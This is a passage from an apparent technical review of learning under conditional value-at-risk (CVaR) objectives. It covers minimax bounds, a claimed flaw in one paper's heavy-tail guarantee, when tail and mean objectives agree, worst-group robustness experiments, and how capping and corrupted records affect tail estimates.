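Mulumudi and colleagues prove their lower bound with a different construction. One outcome has probability 1 − q and gives every model a loss of zero. The remaining probability q is spread almost evenly over m other outcomes. Each of N possible distributions makes half of these outcomes slightly more likely, say by 20%, and the other half 20% less likely. Each distribution has its own best model, which has a loss of c on the less likely outcomes and zero on the rest.

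Any two of the N patterns differ on at least a quarter of the m outcomes, so choosing the wrong model adds at least 0.2 × cq/(4α) to CVaR. Only examples with one of the m outcomes help identify the distribution, and a sample contains about nq such examples. Fano's inequality limits how reliably anyone can pick out one of N possibilities from limited information. It implies that the learner errs at least half the time if nq is below a certain multiple of log N. The rate follows from setting q at this limit and c at (M/q)^(1/p), the largest value the moment condition allows.

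With 1,000 models, 10,000 examples, p = 1.5 and M = 1, q is about 0.00043 and c is about 175. On average, only about four of the 10,000 examples carry any information. A wrong choice adds at least 0.38 to CVaR at α = 0.01, compared with at least 0.0038 to the mean.

The proof sets m to log₂ N, a small error that leaves too few patterns to choose N well-separated ones. A larger m fixes this without weakening the result, because neither the penalty for a wrong choice nor the bound on the information per example depends on m.

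In this construction, every model has zero loss on more than a fraction 1 − α of the examples. VaR is therefore zero, and CVaR is the mean divided by α. The same relation holds in Mansouri's embedding, where θ = 0 is always an optimal threshold. A learner who knew the threshold in advance would face the same lower bounds. The proven difficulty therefore comes from the scarcity of informative examples and the weight of 1/α on each one. Mansouri makes the same point about estimating CVaR under a privacy constraint.

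These constructions alone do not rule out a harder problem with an unknown threshold. But the upper bounds allow for an unknown threshold and match the lower bounds up to constants, so not knowing the threshold can increase the worst case by at most a constant factor.

### A gap in the guarantee for plain CVaR

For 1 < p < 2, the upper bound needs more care. Mulumudi and colleagues claim the rate for the plain CVaR estimate, with the failure probability δ entering only through log(1/δ). Their proof uses their Proposition G.2, a bound for the plain average of n non-negative losses. According to the proposition, the average exceeds the true mean by more than

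2M^(1/p) × (log(2/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p)

with probability at most δ. This is false, because the error of a plain average can grow as a power of 1/δ under a moment condition.

The proof of the proposition caps the losses at (2nM/δ)^(1/p), a level that all n losses stay below with probability at least 1 − δ/2. It then applies Hoeffding's inequality to the capped losses. With p = 1.5, M = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, the cap is about 74,000 and the error bound is about 1,400. For p below 2, this bound grows with n. The proof then switches to the claimed expression, which is 0.18 for the same values, and attributes it to "known results". The paper cites Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi for these results, but their guarantees are for Catoni's estimator.

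A loss with only two values is a counterexample to the theorem of Mulumudi and colleagues. Let the loss be 630,000 with probability two in a billion and 0 otherwise. It satisfies the moment condition with p = 1.5 and M = 1, and its CVaR at α = 0.01 is 0.126. A sample of a million examples contains the large loss with probability 0.002. The CVaR estimate, which averages the 10,000 largest losses, is then at least 63. At δ = 0.001, the theorem limits the probability of an error above 3.9 to 0.001, but here that probability is 0.002.

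The excess risk bound also fails if we add a second model with a loss of 20 on 1% of examples and 0 on the rest, which gives it a CVaR of 20. Whenever the first model's rare loss appears in the sample, the learner picks the second model, and the excess risk is about 19.9. According to the theorem, the excess risk for two models should exceed 8.3 with probability at most 0.001, but here the probability is 0.002.

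A similar example contradicts the paper's theorem for infinite classes, whatever the value of its unspecified constant, because (1/δ)^(1/p) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of a power of log(1/δ) as δ shrinks. The theorem's proof also evaluates every model at the best threshold for the best model, although the learner fits a separate threshold to each one.

According to *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, the plain estimate of a tail risk needs on the order of 1/(αε²δ) samples to reach a relative error of ε, which agrees with the counterexample. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence then takes 50 times as much data. A guarantee that depended only on log(1/δ) would require a much smaller increase.

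Plain CVaR minimisation still achieves the claimed rate at a fixed confidence such as 95%, with the same dependence on n, α and log N. As with the mean, non-negative losses make large underestimates unlikely, so the factor of (1/δ)^(1/p) applies only to overestimating the best model's CVaR. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) bounds how far plain averages can underestimate the mean, and covers infinite classes and moments of order between 1 and 2. With a finite second moment, the bound depends on the confidence in the same way as for bounded losses.

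### Truncation closes the gap

A high-confidence guarantee requires a robust estimate. Mulumudi and colleagues also study a truncated estimate, which caps every loss at (Mn)^(1/p) before computing CVaR. In the counterexample the cap is 10,000, so the rare loss raises the estimate to 1 instead of 63, and the learner chooses the right model.

The error analysis follows that of the truncated mean, with each term divided by α. Setting the cap at B = (Mn/log(N/δ))^(1/p) gives an error of order

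(1/α) × M^(1/p) × (log(N/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p).

The cap that Mulumudi and colleagues use does not depend on δ. Besides a term for the complexity of the class, their bound is (1/α) × M^(1/p) × n^(−(p−1)/p) multiplied by

1/(p − 1) + √(8 log(1/δ)) + (2/3) log(1/δ),

which is about 14 for p = 1.5 and δ = 0.001.

Their proof of this bound also has a gap. They describe the term for the choice of threshold as being of order 1/√n and then leave it out. But the thresholds range from 0 to B, and the standard argument the proof relies on gives a term of order B/(α√n). With B = (Mn)^(1/p) and p below 2, that term grows with n.

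For a finite class, the auxiliary variable of Mhammedi and colleagues repairs the proof, because its sample average exceeds the CVaR estimate by at most a small fraction. Since the moment condition limits CVaR to (M/α)^(1/p), the unknown threshold adds an error of order

(M/α)^(1/p) × √(log(N/δ)/(nα)).

The error that the threshold adds is at most a constant times the main rate once nα exceeds log(N/δ). With a million examples, 1,000 models, p = 1.5, M = 1, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the threshold adds about 1.1, compared with 2.4 for the main rate before constants. The rate for 1 < p ≤ 2 therefore holds for truncated estimation.

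Mulumudi and colleagues also consider dependent data, such as a time series in which dependence decays exponentially over time. Their upper bound replaces n with about n/log n, because they treat each block of roughly log n consecutive examples as one independent example. They claim a matching lower bound, but their proof assumes the learner sees only one example from each block. A real learner sees all of them, so the proof does not show that losing the factor of log n is unavoidable.

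### What earlier bounds assumed

Earlier guarantees for CVaR required stronger assumptions about the losses. Mhammedi and colleagues trace the first deviation bounds to 2007. Those bounds covered only bounded continuous variables, and one of the two directions had a worse dependence on α than necessary, which a 2010 paper corrected. Later work extended the bounds to unbounded losses with light tails and then to losses with finite moments. All of these bounds were for estimating a single CVaR rather than choosing a model.

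Lee and colleagues proved a bound for whole classes of models with bounded losses. It uses the Rademacher average, which measures how well a class can fit random noise on the actual data and can therefore be much smaller than a worst-case measure of complexity. However, their error is of order 1/(α√n) instead of 1/√(nα), which would suggest that the data needed grows by a factor of 1/α² even for bounded losses. At α = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss until n reaches about 615,000, even for a class with zero complexity.

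Mhammedi and colleagues obtained the correct dependence on nα for losses between 0 and 1. Their bound on the error is of order √(CVaR × K/(nα)), plus smaller terms, where CVaR is computed on the training sample and K measures complexity. The bound is therefore tighter for models with a low training CVaR. For N models with equal prior weight, K is log N plus a term for the confidence level.

Holland and Haress (2021), in *Learning with risk-averse feedback under potentially heavy tails*, allowed unbounded losses with finite variance, but required the distribution function to change neither too fast nor too slowly near the VaR. Their algorithm runs several stochastic-gradient processes and robustly chooses among the resulting models. Mulumudi and colleagues say that minimax results largely assume light tails, and cite as an example a 2024 paper by El Hanchi, Maddison and Erdogdu on linear regression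 under a quantile risk. Gupte, Prashanth and Bhat (2026), in *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples*, bounded the mean squared error of risk estimates for unbounded losses, but for smooth variants of CVaR.

In reinforcement learning, an agent uses sampled transitions between states to learn a rule for choosing actions. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) studies an objective that applies CVaR at every step. An informal argument in the paper gives an extra factor of 1/α in the number of samples needed, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, because only the worst α share of outcomes counts. This factor disappears from the paper's lower bound when α is at least γ, the discount factor that sets how much the agent values each later step.

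*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) derives a lower bound on the number of samples needed for CVaR that grows as 1/α², while the best earlier bound grew as 1/α. The new bound grows more slowly with the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), so, ignoring constants and logarithms, it exceeds the earlier one only when α is below about (1 − γ)², which is 0.01 for γ = 0.9 and 0.0001 for γ = 0.99.

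If the objective applies CVaR step by step to bounded rewards, a data requirement that grows as 1/α² is hard to reconcile with Mansouri's rate. The error at each step is then of order 1/√(nα), and planning over many steps multiplies it by powers of the horizon, which do not depend on α, so the data requirement would grow only as 1/α. The paper's CVaR bound rests on a general result stated for a fixed risk measure, so the 1/α² growth may not continue as α shrinks towards zero.

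## When the tail objective is no harder than the mean

Minimax rates describe the hardest problem that satisfies an assumption, and many problems are easier. A learner also only has to find the model with the lowest CVaR, not measure that CVaR. Sometimes choosing the model with the lowest average loss, or even the lowest median loss, gives the same answer with far less data.

The tail objective is no harder than the mean even in the constructions used to prove the lower bounds. In those constructions, CVaR equals the mean divided by α, so both objectives rank the models identically, and minimising the average loss works about as well as minimising CVaR. The multiplier in the bounds appears only because an error of ε in CVaR corresponds to a smaller error, αε, in the mean.

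### Classification errors

Suppose a deterministic classifier with 0/1 loss is wrong on a fraction e of examples. Errors make up a share e/α of the tail, or all of it once e reaches α, so CVaR is

min(1, e/α).

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, used this formula to prove that a classifier with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR. If the lowest error rate is below α, the two objectives have the same minimisers. Every classifier with an error rate above α has a CVaR of 1, so at α = 0.01, error rates of 3% and 30% give the same CVaR.

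Two classifiers with error rates of 0.4% and 0.6% have CVaRs of 0.4 and 0.6 at α = 0.01. With about 10,000 test examples for each, the difference in error rates is twice its standard error. Comparing their CVaRs takes the same number of examples, because the difference and its standard error are both 100 times as large.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had already proved a similar result for robust objectives that limit the adversary by an f-divergence, such as χ² or KL. As long as the robust risk is below 1, ranking classifiers by it gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary error rate. Tuning a model by its worst-case error rate under such a constraint therefore leads to the same settings as tuning it by accuracy.

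The equivalence depends on the 0/1 loss, which is hard to minimise directly, so classifiers usually train on a substitute such as log loss. Suppose a two-class model always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.99 and is right 98% of the time. Its mean log loss is 0.10 and its CVaR at α = 0.01 is 4.6. A model that gives both classes a probability of 0.5 on every example has a mean and a CVaR of 0.69, so its CVaR is lower even though its predictions are useless. Curi and colleagues saw this in logistic regression, where directly minimising the CVaR of the training loss led to nearly uniform predictions with a low CVaR and poor accuracy.

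### Randomised classifiers

A classifier that makes random choices can have a lower CVaR than any deterministic classifier with the same error rate. In an example from Zhai and colleagues, five models are each right 90% of the time, and no two are wrong on the same example. If the system picks one of the five at random for each prediction, the average accuracy is still 90%, but no example has more than a 20% chance of an error. CVaR at α = 0.1 is then 0.2, compared with 1 for any one of the models.

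This calculation averages over the random choice of model before taking the tail. If we instead take the tail over the actual decisions, a tenth of them are wrong and CVaR is 1 again. Randomising therefore spreads the risk of error over more cases without reducing the number of errors. A majority vote would always be right in this example, but only because the five models never fail together.

Zhai and colleagues built such ensembles by repeatedly training models on reweighted data and then choosing the probability of using each one. On four datasets, the ensembles had much lower test CVaR than a single classifier when α was small, and about the same when α was large. Training took three to six times as long with 30 models, and accuracy fell on majority-group examples. Zhai and colleagues also point out that people could exploit random decisions, for example by resubmitting a credit card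 application until it succeeds.

When random choices are allowed, the two objectives can have different minimisers, and finding the CVaR minimiser again requires information about the tail. The paper's convergence guarantees cover only CVaR on the training data.

### Losses that differ only in scale

Suppose every model's loss has the same distribution as c × Z, where Z is a fixed non-negative random variable and c depends on the model. The loss's mean, median and CVaR are then c times those of Z. If all three are finite and positive for Z, the model with the smallest c is best by all three measures, and the learner can use whichever is easiest to estimate.

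Suppose losses follow the index-3 Pareto distribution and one model's losses are 10% larger than another's. If they are 10% larger on every example, a single example is enough to rank the models. The comparison is harder when the models have their extreme losses on different examples. If the models' test losses are independent, the difference reaches two standard errors with about 100 examples per model for the median, 295 for the mean and 39,000 for CVaR at α = 0.01.

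A tail index of 1.5 slows the convergence of the sample mean but not of the sample median. A heavier tail therefore makes the median more useful, provided the losses differ only in scale.

The median can mislead badly when the tails have different shapes. If we halve the index-1.5 loss, its mean becomes 1.5, equal to that of the index-3 loss. Its median is lower (0.79 against 1.26), but its CVaR at α = 0.01 is 32.3 against 7.0. A learner who relied on the median would choose the model with more than four times the CVaR. Whether two tails have the same shape depends on rare losses, so we cannot justify the shortcut from ordinary losses alone.

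### Regression when the model can fit the true function

Suppose an outcome is a true function of the input plus noise, and at every input the noise is symmetric with a single peak at zero. Let the loss be the absolute error. If a prediction is off by d, its loss is at most t when the noise falls in an interval of length 2t centred at distance |d| from the peak. The noise is most likely to fall in this interval when d is zero. Predicting with the true function therefore gives the lowest chance of a loss above t, for every t and at every input.

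The true function therefore minimises the mean and CVaR at every α, as long as they are finite. The same holds for squared error, because squaring keeps the errors in the same order. It also holds when the noise is larger at some inputs than at others.

The objectives share a minimiser, but the amount of data needed to estimate it accurately depends on which objective is used. In the simplest case, the true function is a constant. Minimising the average absolute error on a sample of size n gives the sample median. Minimising the CVaR of the absolute error gives the midpoint between the sample's upper and lower α/2 quantiles, because at the optimum half of the worst errors are on each side. The table gives n times the variance of each estimate in large samples, with α = 0.01.

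| Training objective | Gaussian noise | Student's t noise, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 1 | 3 |
| Average absolute error | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| CVaR of absolute error | 12 | 434 |

With Student's t noise, CVaR training needs about 234 times as many examples as training on the average absolute error to estimate the constant equally well. Near the true constant, excess CVaR grows as the square of the distance from it. On the same data, the median, which minimises the average absolute error, therefore has on average about 1/234 of the excess CVaR of the estimate from CVaR training. Minimising the average absolute error is the better way to get a low CVaR in this case.

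Duchi and Namkoong similarly point out that when a linear regression model is correct, the true parameters often minimise the robust objective as well as the average loss. Estimates from the robust objective may still be less precise than those from least squares.

The two objectives have different minimizers when a model can improve its predictions on some inputs only by making others worse. Suppose the correct value is 0 for 99% of inputs and 10 for the other 1%, with no noise, and the model can only predict one constant. Predicting 0 minimizes the average absolute error at 0.1, but CVaR at α = 0.01 is then 10. Predicting 5 minimizes CVaR, with an error of 5 on every input. A model that can distinguish the two kinds of input predicts 0 and 10 correctly and has zero loss under both objectives.

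Research on covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome does not, has reached a similar conclusion. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) describes earlier results in which reweighting the training data was unnecessary if the model class contained the true function, but could matter if it did not. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) argues that large models are flexible enough to approximately meet the first condition.

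Those results only partly apply to CVaR, because its adversary can also give more weight to examples with unusually large noise. If the noise is skewed, average loss and CVaR have different minimisers even when the model can represent any function. For exponential noise with mean 1, the prediction that minimises average absolute error is 0.69 above the noise-free value, while the prediction that minimises CVaR at α = 0.01 is 2.65 above it.

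### Models that fit every training example

If a model's loss is below some small number on every training example, its average loss and its CVaR are below that number too. Large neural networks often reach this point, and then neither objective can be reduced much further. Curi and colleagues suggest that this is why CVaR training and ordinary training gave similar results with ResNet-18, an image classifier, while CVaR training had a clear advantage with another network, VGG16.

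A low training loss is weak evidence that a model will do well on new tail examples. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) shows this by comparing ordinary training with a method that minimises the average loss of the worst-performing group. This worst-group objective resembles CVaR, but the groups are labelled in advance. The Waterbirds dataset shows birds against land or water backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. CelebA contains celebrity photographs used to predict hair colour, and its smallest group is blond men. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences that agree, contradict each other or do neither. Across the three datasets, the smallest groups make up between 0.7% and 1.2% of the training data.

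After full training, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. The table gives their accuracy on the worst group in the test data.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, full training | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Worst-group loss, full training | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Average loss, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
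| Worst-group loss, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

On Waterbirds, the fully trained model made no errors on any group of training images, each with at least 56 examples, yet it was wrong on 40% of the worst group at test time. If a model fixed in advance made no errors on 56 new examples from a group, its error rate on that group would be below about 5.2% with 95% confidence. That bound doesn't apply to the training images, because training had already used them to choose the model. A flexible model can memorise a few dozen rare examples without learning what they have in common.

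Stopping early prevents the model from fitting all the training data, so the two objectives again produce different models. Ordinary training then fits the rare groups poorly, while worst-group training fits them but lowers average accuracy by one to three percentage points. A strong penalty on large parameters had a similar effect on the two image datasets but did not help on MultiNLI. Even with the penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest.

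*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) explains why changing the objective may not change the learned model. In a linear model with squared error and more parameters than examples, every gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If those inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the data, so any reweighting that drives the training loss to zero ends at the same model as ordinary training. The paper extends this result to very wide networks, where the two models' predictions become nearly identical. The extension assumes that every example's weight settles at a positive value, which CVaR does not guarantee because it gives zero weight to examples outside the tail.

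Recent experiments still find large gaps between average and worst-group accuracy. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), ordinary training on CelebA reaches 95.0% accuracy on average but 57.6% on the worst group, while worst-group training reaches 92.9% on average and 88.9% on the worst group. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reweights difficult groups while training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and finds that reweighting works best with strong regularisation. Without it, the extra weight can lead the model to memorise patterns specific to a group.

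Training only a few parameters can still give good tail performance. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapts models pretrained to make predictions from tables. Robust training raised average worst-group accuracy from 47.3% to 72.6% when applied to 0.016% of the parameters, and from 48.0% to 69.0% when applied to nearly all of them. However, in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), robust worst-group training on about 800 examples often took several hundred passes through the data and sometimes reduced accuracy on majority groups.

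### A narrower tail without a wider gap

Futami and Fujisawa, in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (November 2026), tested directly whether the gap between training and validation CVaR grows as α shrinks. They fitted logistic regression to flight data, using between 512 and 32,768 training examples, and added a little random noise to the fitted parameters. They then measured CVaR for the worst 80%, 50%, 20% and 5% of losses. The loss was the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so it lay between 0 and 1.

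The theoretical bound on the gap is proportional to the smaller of 1/(α√n) and 2/√(αn), so it is about seven times as large at α = 0.05 as at α = 0.8. The estimated gap was below the bound in every setting, but it did not grow consistently as the tail narrowed. Both the estimated gap and the bound fell as the sample grew. Adding more noise to the parameters lowered the bound but often raised the estimated gap, which also suggests that the bound is a poor predictor of how the gap differs between settings.

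The experiment is only a mild test of tail learning. The loss was bounded, so it could not be heavy-tailed, and the model had only eight parameters. Training minimised the usual logistic loss rather than CVaR, so it did not specifically push the model to fit the worst training examples. The gap was also an average of positive and negative differences over many samples, so it measures only how over-optimistic training CVaR is on average. An unbiased CVaR estimate can still vary widely from one sample to the next.

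### When the extra cost is real

Even when the mean and CVaR have the same minimiser, anyone who needs the value of CVaR itself, for example to set a financial reserve, still has to estimate the tail average. The multipliers for a single fixed model then apply, in absolute or relative form depending on which kind of accuracy is required.

The tail objective does make choosing a model harder when the two objectives favour different models and only rare losses can be used to tell which has the lower CVaR. Suppose two models have the same index-3 losses up to the VaR at α = 0.01, but beyond that point one model's losses exceed the VaR by 30% more. Their CVaRs differ by 0.70, the same as when all of one model's losses were 10% larger, but their medians are now identical and can't be used to distinguish them. For a difference of two standard errors, comparing CVaRs takes about 48,000 independent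 test losses per model, and comparing means takes about 140,000.

In this example, comparing means also ranks the models correctly, but it needs more data because the ordinary losses add noise but no information. If the second model had slightly lower ordinary losses, its mean could be lower while its CVaR remained higher. More data would then make a learner who compares means more confident in the wrong choice. Correcting that choice would require tail losses or a justified assumption about them.

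When the variance is finite, the number of examples needed to tell two models apart is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between their CVaRs, so a model with a far worse tail may be easy to reject. The extra data is needed mainly when the gap is small compared with the variation among the models' largest losses.

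## Extreme examples, faulty records and stability

Robust methods stabilise an estimate of the mean by limiting the influence of the largest losses. CVaR is an average of those losses, so the same methods can remove much of what it measures. For example, at δ = 0.001 the trimmed mean drops nine losses from each end of the sample. Among 10,000 losses with tail index 1.5, the nine largest make up on average about a tenth of the total loss, but 44% of the total in the worst 1%. If the learner keeps them, almost half of the CVaR estimate comes from nine records, and some of those records may be wrong.

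### The influence of one record

If every loss lies between 0 and B, changing one of n records moves the average by at most B/n. CVaR gives each record a weight of at most 1/(nα), so one record moves the estimate by at most B/(nα). Mansouri shows that CVaR can reach this limit when nα is at least 1. If all losses are 0 and one of them becomes B, CVaR rises from 0 to B/(nα). With 10,000 records and α = 0.01, one record can move the mean by up to 0.01% of B and CVaR by up to 1% of B.

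Changing a loss affects CVaR only if the loss is in the tail before or after the change. In a sample whose VaR is 21.5, changing a loss from 1 to 20 changes the mean but not CVaR. If losses have no upper limit, a single record can move either estimate by any amount, and a sufficiently large error moves CVaR about 1/α times as far as the mean.

### The cost of capping losses

Capping replaces every loss above B with B. This lowers the mean by the average excess over the cap, which for a Pareto loss with index a is B^(1−a)/(a − 1). If the cap is above the VaR, CVaR falls by the same amount divided by α. At index 1.5, a cap of 1,000 affects about one loss in 32,000. It lowers the mean by 0.063 out of 3, or 2%, and CVaR at α = 0.01 by 6.3 out of 64.6, or 10%. The cap would need to be about 21,500 for CVaR to fall by the same percentage as the mean does here.

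A lower cap also makes the estimate less variable. The table shows both effects for 10,000 examples with index 1.5. The last column gives the root mean squared error, which combines the two.

| Cap | Mean lowered by | CVaR lowered by | Standard error of CVaR estimate | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 20.0 | 3.4 | 20.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 11.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 2.0 | 19.1 | 19.2 |
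| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.6 | 35.0 | 35.0 |

A cap of 1,000 is therefore a reasonable choice at this sample size, despite its 10% bias. With a million examples, the standard errors are a tenth as large and the biases are the same, so 10,000 is the best of the four caps. At index 3, the problem almost disappears, and a cap of 100 lowers CVaR by only 0.005 out of 6.96.

### Two robust estimates of CVaR

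In *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla drop very large losses instead of capping them. Their estimate adds up the losses between the sample VaR and an upper limit, then divides by nα. The limit for the i-th loss is (Mi/log(1/δ))^(1/p), the truncation threshold for estimating the mean of i losses, so it rises with i. The method requires known values of p and M, with p between 1 and 2, and a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function. Then the estimate is off by more than x with probability at most 8 exp(−cn(αx)^(p/(p−1))), where c depends on the distribution. This gives the usual heavy-tailed error rate, multiplied by 1/α. But the limit depends on δ, so the bound applies to differently tuned estimates at different values of x.

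A rising limit suits online problems, where a learner must act before seeing all the data. On a fixed dataset, a rising limit makes the estimate depend on the order of the records. For the index-1.5 loss with p = 1.25, M = 6 and δ = 0.001, the limit is below the true VaR for the first 53 examples, so they contribute almost nothing. The limit reaches about 1,400 at the 10,000th example. On average, the estimate from 10,000 examples is too low by about 13, a fifth of the true CVaR. Applying the final limit to every example would reduce the bias to 8, and capping larger losses at that limit would reduce it to 5.3.

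In *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails* (2020), an earlier version of their 2021 paper, Holland and Haress split the data into two halves to estimate CVaR. They estimate the VaR from one half. In the other half, they set every loss below that threshold to zero, apply a robust mean estimator such as Catoni's or median-of-means, and divide the result by α. If the variance is finite and their condition on the distribution function near the VaR holds, the error is of order (1/α)√(log(1/δ)/n).

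This construction is inefficient when the tail is only moderately heavy. It averages whole losses above the threshold, so the estimate takes the full effect of both errors in the threshold and chance variation in the number of tail losses. For the index-3 loss at α = 0.01, with a Catoni-type mean and a large sample of n records in total, the variance is about 17,100/n, compared with 2,149/n for the plain estimate. The robust estimate therefore needs about eight times as much data to match the plain one's ordinary accuracy. Averaging the excesses over the threshold and then adding the threshold back, as in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, would cut the variance to about 4,300/n with the same split. Holland and Haress mention a similar change to their learning procedure to avoid the condition on the distribution function.

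They tested the estimator on folded normal, log-normal and Pareto losses, scaled to similar interquartile ranges, and ran 10,000 trials in each setting. The Catoni version had the smallest average error over a range of sample sizes and tail fractions. Median-of-means and the rising limit of Prashanth and colleagues were biased enough to do worse on average than an ordinary mean of the same thresholded losses. All four methods used the split sample, so the experiment does not show whether any of them beats the plain CVaR estimate from all the data.

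### Using a robust estimate to choose a model

A robust estimate is easy to compute for a given model but hard to minimise over many models, because it may not be convex even when the loss is. Holland and Haress therefore use it only to compare models that are already trained. They divide the training data into k parts, train one model on each by stochastic gradient descent, and keep the model with the lowest robust CVaR estimate on separate data.

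The parallel runs serve the same purpose as the blocks in median-of-means. If a run's average excess risk is r, Markov's inequality implies that its excess risk is above e × r with probability at most 1/e. At δ = 0.001, the theorem requires ten runs, and the chance that ten independent runs are all that bad is below 0.00005. The robust comparison then has to find one of the good runs. For a convex loss with bounded slope and a bounded set of parameters, the excess CVaR is of order (1/α)√(log(1/δ)/n), up to a slightly larger logarithmic factor.

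The experiments used linear regression with two coefficients, 500 training examples and α = 0.05, so the tail contained about 25 examples. The noise was normal, log-normal or Pareto, and the loss was either the absolute or the squared error. Over 250 trials, the procedure reached a lower excess CVaR than ordinary CVaR minimisation and two robust gradient methods, and used far fewer gradient evaluations. It also did well with squared error and Pareto noise of index 2.1, a case the theorem excludes because the squared noise has index 1.05 and therefore infinite variance. However, these problems are small, and the algorithm could pass over the data several times, while the theorem covers a single pass.

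### When some of the records are wrong

Suppose someone enters a random 1% of index-1.5 losses in cents instead of dollars, making them 100 times too large. The mean doubles, from 3 to about 6, while CVaR at α = 0.01 rises from 64.6 to about 320. About 91% of the losses in the worst 1% are now false. Above 100, the contaminated distribution is still an exact power law with index 1.5, so checking the shape of the tail would not reveal the mistake.

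If the fraction η of wrong records reaches α, the whole apparent tail can consist of errors. Errors can also hide a real tail. For example, replacing the worst 1% of these losses with zeros lowers the mean to 2.4 and CVaR to 16.8.

Below η = α, capping limits the damage. With a cap of B, each false record moves CVaR by at most B/(nα), so ηn false records move it by at most ηB/α. The moment condition (p, M) limits the bias from the cap to M/(αB^(p−1)). Choosing B = (M/η)^(1/p) makes the two terms equal, and together they come to

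(2/α) × M^(1/p) × η^((p−1)/p).

Mulumudi and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this order, using a pair of distributions. In one, the loss is always 0. In the other, it equals (M/η)^(1/p) with probability η and is otherwise 0, which satisfies the moment condition exactly. For η up to α, the second has a CVaR of

(η/α) × (M/η)^(1/p) = (1/α) × M^(1/p) × η^((p−1)/p).

Corrupting a fraction η of the probability can turn either distribution into the other. A learner who sees only zeros therefore cannot tell whether the loss is always 0 or someone has erased the large values. As in the lower bound for the mean, the learner cannot avoid an error of at least half the gap, but here more data do not help.

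With p = 1.5, M = 1 and α = 0.01, a corruption rate of 0.1% gives a gap of 10 for CVaR, compared with 0.1 for the mean. Capping guarantees an error of at most 20, which is almost useless here because the moment condition already limits CVaR to 21.5. Reducing the guaranteed error to 2 would require a corruption rate of one in a million.

Mulumudi and colleagues also propose a truncated median-of-means method for whole classes of models. It shuffles the records, caps the terms of the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, applies median-of-means to the capped terms and minimises the result over the model and θ. The stated error has one term at the usual heavy-tailed sampling rate and another of order (1/α)M^(1/p)η^((p−1)/p). This result assumes that the adversary chooses which records to corrupt without seeing the data or the shuffle.

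The proof allows a good block to exceed its share of false records by a small fixed margin, but the final bound omits the error this margin adds. When η is small, that error would dominate the bound. The rate for the corruption term is still correct, because capping alone achieves it if the learner knows p, M and η well enough to set the cap.

The larger obstacle is computation. A median of block averages is generally not convex, and the proposed search compares models on a fine grid. Mulumudi and colleagues acknowledge that this is feasible only in low dimensions. With ten grid values for each of 20 parameters, the search would have to compare 10^20 models.

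### Telling real extremes from mistakes

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found that faulty or unusual records can undo the benefit of tail training. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 examples from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They compared ordinary training with CVaR and the χ² robust objective, measuring accuracy on average and on the worst of four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. Models trained with either tail objective were less accurate than those trained ordinarily, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training even though their losses fell steadily.

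Zhai and colleagues next removed suspected outliers. They trained a model on average loss, deleted the 200 examples with the highest losses and repeated this five times, which removed a fifth of the data. On the remaining examples, both tail objectives performed well and were stable. Flipping 20% of the labels at random then harmed ordinary training slightly and the tail objectives badly.

The label-flipping result is the stronger evidence about mistakes because the experimenters knew which labels were wrong. A correct but difficult example may also have a high loss, and deleting a thousand of those would make the task easier too. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may remove good records and keep bad ones.

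To limit the effect of outliers, DORO drops the highest-loss fraction η of each training batch and then applies CVaR or the χ² objective to the rest. The user chooses η, which should be at least the true share of outliers. This improved accuracy and stability on the original COMPAS data, and the paper also reports improvements on an image dataset and a text dataset.

When losses are heavy-tailed and all the data are correct, DORO changes the objective considerably. Dropping the worst 0.5% and averaging the worst 1% of what remains gives 22.7 for the index-1.5 loss, compared with a CVaR of 64.6, and 4.7 for the index-3 loss, compared with 7.0. More data will not remove either difference. DORO can also drop a rare group from the objective if the group makes up less than η of the data and has the highest losses, although protecting such groups is often the reason for using CVaR.

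*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar filter to a smoother robust objective, discarding the observations that fit worst. Its convergence result assumes that discarding them eliminates the outliers' effect in large samples. That assumption is plausible for gross data errors, but it does not help identify a correct record with an enormous loss.

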